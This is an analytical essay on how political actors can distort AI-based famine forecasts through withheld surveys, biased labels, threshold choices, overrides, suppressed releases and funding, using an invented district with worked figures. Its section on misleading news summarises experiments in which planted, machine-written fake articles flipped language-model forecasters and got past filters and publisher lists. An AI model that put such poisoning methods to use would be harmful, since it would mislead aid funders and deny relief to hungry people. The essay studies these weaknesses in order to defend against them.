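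An invented district shows how much the first two can matter. A model estimates the chance that the district will be in crisis in three months from its levels of conflict, child malnutrition and food prices. Each level is on a standard scale, where 0 is the average for all districts and 1 is one standard deviation above it. The model calculates

log-odds = −1.5 + 1.2 × conflict + 0.9 × malnutrition + 0.6 × prices

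and converts the total *s* into a probability, 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*s*)). The district has values of 1.0 for conflict, 1.5 for malnutrition and 1.0 for prices, so the total is 1.65 and the probability is 0.84. A relief fund pays out at 0.6.

| Situation | Probability of crisis | Does the fund pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Full data and honest labels | 0.84 | Yes |
| Malnutrition survey withheld, average (0) filled in | 0.57 | No |
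| Full data, but a fifth of past crises recorded as non-crises | 0.67 | Yes |
| Both | 0.46 | No |

In the second case, an official refused the survey team its permits and the software filled in the missing data with the average, so nobody had to falsify a number.

### Input data

A group that controls access to a place can withhold data about it, as the Houthis did in 2019. Whoever chairs the analysis can also leave out existing data, as Sudan's working group did in 2024. The effect on a model depends on how its developers handle missing data.

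Machefer and colleagues filled missing values for conflict and displacement with zero. This is reasonable for a conflict database that covers the whole world, where no entry usually means no recorded violence. It is riskier for displacement, because a country that reports no figure then looks like one where nobody has fled. The number of displaced people was also the most influential of the model's conflict inputs. For some other inputs, they left missing values blank, and the model learned from past cases what a blank usually meant. If surveyors in the past mostly skipped quiet districts, such a model could treat a besieged district that surveyors can't reach as a quiet one.

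The easiest protection is to report the gap in the data. For the invented district, the publisher could say that the probability is 0.35 if malnutrition is one standard deviation below average and 0.89 if it is two standard deviations above. The publisher could also say that malnutrition only has to be 0.12 standard deviations above average for the forecast to pass the trigger. Because conflict and prices are both well above average, a fund manager would have good reason to think malnutrition is at least that high.

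Pedersen's CERES, the commercial model covering 43 countries, already flags a country when fewer than three of its six types of data are available, and widens the published range. But a government could withhold one decisive survey without triggering the flag, so the flag should depend on how much the missing data could change the forecast.

Admitting a gap in the data can be politically sensitive. In *The Politics of Information and Analysis*, Maxwell and Hailey describe an argument over areas of Nigeria that analysts couldn't reach. Some wanted to give these areas the same ratings as places that teams had assessed, although hunger was probably worse in the unreached areas. Others wanted to leave them blank on the map, which would have shown how much territory the government did not control. In Yemen, analysts coloured in the whole map by giving inaccessible areas the ratings of neighbouring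 ones.

Reporting a gap in the data also doesn't remove the reason for creating one. *Classification with Strategically Withheld Data* (Krishnaswamy, Li and colleagues, 2020) studies this problem using college admissions. An applicant who took two tests can submit only the better score, and the college can't tell whether they took another test. The paper proposes a model in which hiding a score never improves the applicant's result.

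A forecaster dealing with a government that wants a low forecast could fill gaps in the data with a high value. If the software assumed malnutrition of 2.0 whenever a survey was missing, withholding the survey would raise the district's probability from 0.84 to 0.89, so the government would gain nothing by hiding it. But surveys also go missing because donors cut budgets, and the rule would then raise false alarms. It would also give anyone who wanted aid a reason to hide a survey that showed well-fed children.

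Krishnaswamy and colleagues assume that everyone wants the same answer. In a hunger crisis, some parties want a high forecast and others want a low one. To prevent either side from gaining by withholding a survey, the forecast would have to be the same with or without it, which is only possible if the model ignores the survey.

One way to protect a forecast is to use data that no party to the crisis can block, such as satellite readings of rainfall and vegetation. But satellites are a poor guide to child malnutrition or the effects of a siege, so forecasts that rely on them are less accurate. Whoever owns the data can also withhold it. CERES gets its vegetation readings from NASA, so the United States could cut them off, though a warring government couldn't.

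A sensible compromise is to run two models, one with all the data and one with only the data that local parties can't block, and publish both forecasts. Developers would have to fit the second model separately, because conflict and price data would stand in for part of the missing malnutrition data. If the forecasts diverged soon after a ministry started supplying new figures, analysts would know to check those figures. Tim Hoffine of FEWS NET warns in Button's article against relying too heavily on one source, such as government price data that may stop being available.

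### News written to mislead a model

Anyone can publish a news story, so outsiders can change the input of a model that reads the news without controlling any territory. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, had a language model write a false news report for each of 491 forecasting questions about share prices, sports, politics and economic data. They assumed an attacker who knows only the question and can do nothing except publish.

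On the politics questions, the researchers first gave the false article directly to a simple forecaster built on a language model. When its earlier forecast had disagreed with the article, it switched sides 88 percent of the time. The researchers then rebuilt two leading systems, in which a model searches the news repeatedly, and let them search as usual. Searching widely makes these systems good forecasters, but it also makes them likely to find a fake article. The two systems found the planted article in 97 and 98 percent of runs, and 74 and 63 percent of their opposing forecasts switched sides.

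A user might not notice the effect of an invented article. On the share-price questions, average accuracy barely changed, from 48 to 52 percent. But accuracy fell from 50 to 15 percent when the article pointed the wrong way, and rose from 46 to 86 percent when it pointed the right way. The two effects cancelled out because the invented articles were right about half the time. A government denying a real famine would be wrong every time, so its interference should eventually lower the accuracy scores, provided somebody records the true outcome.

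The experiment didn't use questions or models concerned with hunger. The effect also weakened with time, from 72 percent of opposing forecasts at seven days to 54 percent at 30 days, and hunger forecasts look one to twelve months ahead. It would probably take many fake articles to shift a model that counts how often thousands of articles mention drought or pests. Systems that use language models to interpret local news, such as the World Bank's, are more like the ones in the experiment.

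One defence is to accept only known publishers, but it fails when false articles carry a trusted publisher's name. *The Corroboration Illusion* (Lu and Zhang, 2026) tested this defence with smaller models on 500 questions. The same false articles moved forecasts by 0.21 whether the label was a major news agency or an obscure site. When the software accepted only the 2,000 most frequent publishers, articles from unknown sites had no effect, but the effect returned in full when the researchers put a trusted publisher's name on the fakes.

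Lu and Zhang conclude that a list of approved publishers works only if nobody can forge the source, for example if publishers sign their articles digitally. Digital signatures would not be enough to protect hunger forecasts, because a ministry can publish a false harvest report through the state news agency with a genuine signature. A strict list would also shut out small local outlets, which may be the first to report hunger.

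Filters have a similar drawback. Zhang and Stadie had the forecasting model judge each passage before using it. This removed 99.7 percent of the invented articles, but also 34 percent of genuine passages and 47 percent of fresh genuine articles. A model can't tell a true event that is new to it from an invented one, so it could easily discard an early report of starvation. About two thirds of real articles with one altered fact got past the filter, although they changed fewer forecasts.

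Another defence was to split the archive into eight parts, make a forecast from each and take the median, so that one fake could affect only one forecast. Four versions of the fake were enough to weaken this defence. Combining it with the filter stopped four fake articles but not sixteen. This defence also works only for a developer who controls the archive.

Hunger forecasters can keep their own archive, which gives them an advantage over systems that search the open web. They should release money only when prices, satellite images or a survey support a forecast based on text. In a besieged town, though, news may be the only evidence, so forecasters should phone people who know the place if a forecast looks suspicious.

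### Labels

Members of a working group can change what a model learns years before anyone runs it, because their figures may become its training data. Political pressure can push those figures up or down. Maxwell and Hailey found that some local officials in Ethiopia deliberately overestimated the number of people in need because they expected higher levels of government to cut it. A model trained on the local figures would learn from numbers that were inflated to allow for those cuts.

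The third case in the table follows from a standard result for data in which some positive cases lack their label. Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, describe the simplest version. If officials record a fraction *c* of true crises, chosen at random, and the model treats the rest as non-crises, it learns

probability of a recorded crisis = *c* × probability of a true crisis

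If a fifth of crises are missing, *c* is 0.8 and the district's forecast falls from 0.84 to 0.67 (0.84 × 0.8). That is still above the trigger of 0.6, so the district gets its money. But the fund now pays only when the true probability is at least 0.75, so districts with a true probability between 0.6 and 0.75 get nothing.

The damage is repairable if the errors are random. The districts stay in the same order of risk, so a fund that always helps the ten worst would choose the same ten. Anyone who knows *c* can also divide by it to recover 0.84.

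Independent auditors could estimate *c* by re-examining a random sample of old ratings. Suppose they found 100 true crises, of which officials had recorded 80. With a sample that size, *c* could plausibly be between 0.72 and 0.88. The corrected probability would then be between 0.76 and 0.93, which is a wide range but entirely above the trigger.

Political errors are unlikely to be random. Suppose instead that officials recorded only half of the crises in districts with fighting and every crisis elsewhere. The invented district's 0.84 would fall to 0.42, while a peaceful district with a true probability of 0.5 would stay at 0.5. The model would wrongly rank the peaceful district as more at risk, and dividing both numbers by one overall rate would not change that order. Auditors would need a separate rate for each kind of district. Bekker and Davis note that learning from such data requires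 further assumptions when nobody knows how the recorded cases were selected. Their method also assumes that every recorded crisis was real, which is doubtful in Houthi-held Yemen.

A more basic difficulty is that auditors cannot weigh children as they were in 2021, so they would depend on old surveys, which often belong to governments and may contain coached answers. Where the surveys are missing or suspect, auditors would be replacing the working group's judgement with their own.

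It would still be worth auditing a random sample of new ratings each year, while people can check them. Developers can also compare models trained on different labels, such as the IPC and FEWS NET ratings that Machefer and colleagues used. If the models disagreed widely about a district, auditors could start there, though the disagreement wouldn't show which label was wrong. The comparison is limited because IPC and FEWS NET often rely on the same surveys.

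### The target and the threshold

The agency that commissions a model usually decides what it predicts and which value triggers action, with advice from its developers and donors. No one is known to have chosen what an AI model predicts in order to protect a government. But a government that disputes only the Phase 5 figures, as South Sudan's did, could welcome a model that predicted only the total number of people in Phase 3 or worse, because that total would not show how many were in Phase 5.

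Developers can also leave out a target for innocent reasons. The JRC team dropped its forecasts of Phase 4 because they worked badly, so an observer can't infer political pressure from a missing target alone. Developers should say which targets they tried and why they dropped any.

Someone who wanted to promote or discredit a model could also do so by choosing which set of ratings to test it against. In Afghanistan, the JRC model scored 0.963 against IPC's ratings and 0.404 against FEWS NET's. The score measures how well the model identifies crises, and a perfect score is 1. Machefer and colleagues explain that the two sets of ratings cover different years, and that 91 percent of the IPC ratings were crises, compared with 29 percent of FEWS NET's.

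Agencies should therefore fix and publish the target, the labels and the threshold before the season starts. They should also test how much the threshold matters. Pedersen changed all of CERES's weights by up to 20 percent and found that the alert level could change in four of the 43 countries. A small manipulation would be most effective in those four countries.

Keeping a threshold secret is a poor way to protect a forecast, although publishing it does help anyone who wants to manipulate the result. If officials know that aid or an embarrassing alert is triggered at 0.6, they know how far they need to move the forecast. But *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) quotes an earlier warning that "information about a classifier may leak" and that outsiders can often work out a rule from its results. A ministry could estimate the trigger after a few payments. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal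 Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) presents a mathematical model in which people respond to past versions of a rule because the current one is hidden, and hiding it leads to more mistakes. Both papers concern people who adjust their own data, so they are only indirect evidence about governments that block surveys.

A gradual payment would reduce the reward for pushing a forecast across a threshold. Suppose the fund paid nothing at 0.4, the full amount at 0.8 and a proportional share in between. Withholding the survey in the invented district would then cut the payment by 56 percent instead of cancelling it. But a small distortion would change the payment in every district between 0.4 and 0.8, whereas with a single threshold it matters only in districts near that threshold.

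### Human override

People must be able to override a model when it is wrong, but the same power lets a working group set aside a forecast it dislikes. The best protection is a public log that records the model's forecast, the published forecast, who asked for the change and what evidence supported it.

Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), set up in 2010, is a partial precedent. It produces the forecasts on which the government bases its budgets, and it has to work closely with ministers who want good news. It publishes a log of substantive contacts with ministers, their advisers and private offices, and opposition members of parliament, according to its *Governance and reporting*. The log appears in the foreword to its main forecast, according to a minister's answer to parliament (Murray, 2025, *Office for Budget Responsibility*). The OBR says it maintains its independence by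 being open about these contacts and the reasons for its judgements.

The first two entries in OBR's *Log of substantive contact* (2020) record emails from the office of the Chancellor, Britain's finance minister, about when the forecast would come out. The log's entries are brief and show that contact took place, but not whether it changed a number. A hunger log should therefore record changes as well as contacts. For the invented district, an entry might read: "Model 0.57, published 0.80. Malnutrition survey blocked in March. Admissions to three clinics have doubled. Change proposed by two nutrition analysts."

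British officials don't imprison forecasters, but in Sana'a or Juba a log with names could show the authorities whom to punish, so it should name organisations or give only the number of people who agreed. A log also encourages officials to apply pressure in ways that leave no record, such as telephoning forecasters or choosing who they are. According to the OBR's annual report for 2025–26, the Treasury is responsible for recruiting the committee that leads the OBR. A log of later contacts would not show how that choice affected a forecast.

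Self-censorship is even harder to record. Maxwell and Hailey found analysts who softened results before anyone asked, out of concern for future access, funding and their own safety. Freezing the model's number before the analysts meet would make any difference between it and the final number visible, even if nobody had requested a change. Publishers should also score the overrides for accuracy. Readers could then see patterns that don't show up in any single entry, such as analysts usually improving the forecast except in districts where the army is fighting.

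### Release

A finished forecast can still be suppressed or withdrawn. Maxwell and Hailey report that South Sudan's Council of Ministers had to review any analysis of famine or extreme hunger, and that the agriculture minister suppressed at least one report. FEWS NET published an alert on northern Gaza, then took it down at its funder's request.

Fixed release dates make a delay obvious. If a forecast is due at noon on the first Monday of each month, people will notice by that afternoon if it is missing. CERES runs automatically every Monday morning, so nobody decides whether a particular week is a good time to publish. The OBR's log records a weaker arrangement, in which a minister's office tells the forecaster when it can publish.

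A timestamp makes later changes visible. CERES keeps its public record in a version-controlled file, where anyone can inspect the history of edits. The owner of such a file can usually rewrite that history, so the protection depends on other people having saved a copy. A publisher could also send each forecast's digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file, to several outside organisations on the day the forecast is published. If anyone later changed even one digit, the file's fingerprint would no longer match the one those organisations received.

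Neither measure prevents a party from distorting the data the day before publication. A rigid timetable may also force the publisher to release a forecast that its makers know is wrong. The publisher should be able to correct it, as long as the old version stays online with a note of what changed and who asked for the change.

Safety is a better reason to delay a forecast, because a detailed one could show a besieging army where people are close to collapse, or expose the few aid workers who could have supplied the data. The publisher should then announce on the due date that it is withholding the forecast for safety reasons, and say when it will review the decision. Officials could abuse this exception, but they would have to do so publicly and repeatedly.

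### Funding and hosting

FEWS NET shut down in 2025 because its only funder froze foreign aid. If five donors each paid a fifth of the cost, losing one would strain the service but not close it. But each donor has its own interests, and donors often belong to the same alliances, so they might leave together. A reserve covering a year's work would let managers refuse a donor's demand and give them time to look for other money.

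A university could run a copy of CERES for very little money, and others could rebuild the JRC model from its public code and data if the European Commission stopped supporting it. But a copy needs new surveys, ratings and satellite readings. If the donor that stops funding a model also stops paying for those data, a copy would preserve the model's past forecasts but couldn't make good new ones.

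Copies of household records can also harm people if the wrong group obtains them. *Seeing Is Predicting* (Iazzolino, McGeer and Stremlau, 2022) cites a Human Rights Watch finding that the Taliban gained access to detailed government databases after taking power in Afghanistan. Outside hosts should therefore hold results for whole areas, while records of individual households stay in as few places as possible.

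Hosting a forecast independently has risks too. In November 2025 the OBR's chairman apologised to the Chancellor for an early release. Murray (2026) reports in *Budgets* that the Treasury then published the OBR's March 2026 forecast on the government's website at the OBR's request. According to a security review quoted by Murray, this "should not diminish the OBR's independence". That may well be true in Britain, where many people would notice a missing forecast within minutes. A hunger forecaster that moved to a ministry's website for better security would give the ministry, an interested party, the power to take the forecast offline.

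### Is a model independent because no person decides?

Some supporters of machine learning say that it "takes politics out of the equation", but Lentz, Gottlieb and colleagues (2020) argue in *2020 Hindsight?* that politics may move to the modellers and their managers, who may be worse at recognising it. A data scientist in another country may treat a ministry's sudden preference for a different survey as a routine update, when an experienced food security analyst would know the reason for it.

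The claim is partly right, because once a model is fixed, bargaining, threats or three weeks of argument in a workshop can't change the number it produces this month. Anyone with the code and data can also repeat the calculation, which is impossible with a working group's discussion. Both are advantages over the process that produced two rival reports on South Sudan.

But people made every choice that the model repeats. In the invented district, aid stopped because a programmer had decided to fill gaps in the data with the average. That decision might have taken a minute, years earlier, with no politics involved, but an official who learned of it could exploit it by withholding any survey that looked bad. A person who rated malnutrition "average" during a siege would have to defend that judgement to colleagues.

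Lentz and colleagues also point out that easily available data can draw attention away from other causes. Weather records are plentiful, while researchers understand the link between conflict and hunger less well. According to earlier research cited by Iazzolino and colleagues, politics may also interfere more with action on conflict forecasts than with action on climate forecasts. The claim of independence is most convincing for a drought in a country at peace, where satellites supply most of the data and few people dispute the cause.

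A model is independent to the extent that interested parties can't change its inputs, labels, rules or release without outsiders noticing. Automation helps with only some of these.

### How the protections compare

| Protection | What it prevents or exposes | How a party could get round it | Who would have to agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data no party can block | Forecasts that depend on a withheld survey | Causing hunger that satellites don't show | Developers |
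| Reported gaps | A blocked survey that passes for an average one | Blocking the survey anyway | Developers |
| Independent label audits | Past ratings pushed up or down | Refusing access to the original surveys | Owners of the surveys |
| Frozen, timestamped forecasts | Later changes to a forecast | Distorting the data beforehand | Publisher |
| Fixed release dates | Delay | Demanding a safety exception | Publisher and funder |
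| Public override logs | Unexplained changes | Unrecorded calls, or fear of reprisals | Publisher and analysts |
| Several funders | Closure by one donor | Persuading the donors to leave together | Donors |
| Copies held elsewhere | Deletion | Cutting off new data | Publisher and data owners |
| Public scoring | Forecasts that are often wrong | Distorting the outcomes as well | Publisher |

A publisher can introduce reported gaps, timestamps and public scoring at little cost and without anyone's permission. Label audits and secure funding are harder to get because they depend on people who may not want to help. But some of the easier protections don't work well without the harder ones.

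Public scoring is the clearest example, because even a fair and fully public contest would favor a model trained on distorted labels if it scored forecasts against the official record. Suppose officials go on hiding a fifth of crises, and a publisher scores two models on many districts like the invented one. A model trained on accurate labels forecasts 0.84, and one trained on the distorted labels forecasts 0.67. The first model has the better average Brier score when measured against what really happened (0.14 compared with 0.16), but the worse score when measured against the official record (0.25 compared with 0.22).

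CERES uses the IPC rating both as one of its inputs and as the outcome against which it scores its forecasts, so this problem affects it twice. A government that held the rating down would lower the forecast and also make the low forecast look accurate. Publishers should therefore score at least some forecasts against surveys that officials didn't control, even if there are only a few dozen a year.

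The protections can also conflict. An override log and open data make pressure easier to see, but they reveal more about analysts and the people they survey. Data that nobody can block are safest from interference but often least informative about starvation. An agency working in a country at war may have to accept a less open log or a less accurate forecast, and should say which it has chosen.

### Retaliation and consent

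A government that can't change a forecast can still punish those who produced it. Ethiopia stopped working with the IPC after the Tigray analysis. According to Maxwell and Hailey, officials in South Sudan fired government technical staff who had worked on a famine finding, although other government bodies later got them reinstated.

A research centre in Europe has no staff in the country to expel and needs no visas, so it can publish more freely than WFP can. But the government may retaliate against the agencies that are there, and the model still depends on their data. If officials responded to a forecast of 0.84 by closing the district to survey teams, the next forecast, made without their data, might be 0.57. A publisher can reduce this danger, but not remove it, by using several sources. Sometimes aid workers will have good reason to argue that reaching people this month matters more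 than a warning about next month.

The argument for withholding a forecast is strongest when donors already know about the crisis and the only dispute is over what to call it. It is weaker when nobody else would report the crisis. An agency should decide whether to publish a forecast before it sees the result, because otherwise each alarming forecast will seem too risky to publish.

Governments also provide things that independence can't. Their ministries own much of the data, and local officials are more likely to act on a forecast they helped to make. Inbal Becker-Reshef of Microsoft's AI for Good Lab told Button that a new model can't immediately have trusted relationships with governments and aid organisations. A foreign model imposed without consent is also open to the charge of "techno-colonialism". Iazzolino and colleagues take that fear seriously and want such models to build on national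 and local knowledge.

Maxwell and Hailey found that discussing results with the authorities first had sometimes made unpopular findings easier to accept. A forecaster could give the government the full result ten days before release, correct any error the government can demonstrate, and publish its objections alongside the forecast, without giving it the power to stop the release.

That arrangement suits a government that wants to be heard, but it will not satisfy one that claims the sole right to say whether its people are hungry. A forecaster may have to publish without that government's consent. A government besieging a town also has a poor claim to speak for the people inside it. Lentz and colleagues note that modellers rarely involve affected communities in designing a model or ask what they think of its results. Consulting them on both, where it is safe, would improve the forecast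 and give it some legitimacy that doesn't depend on the government.
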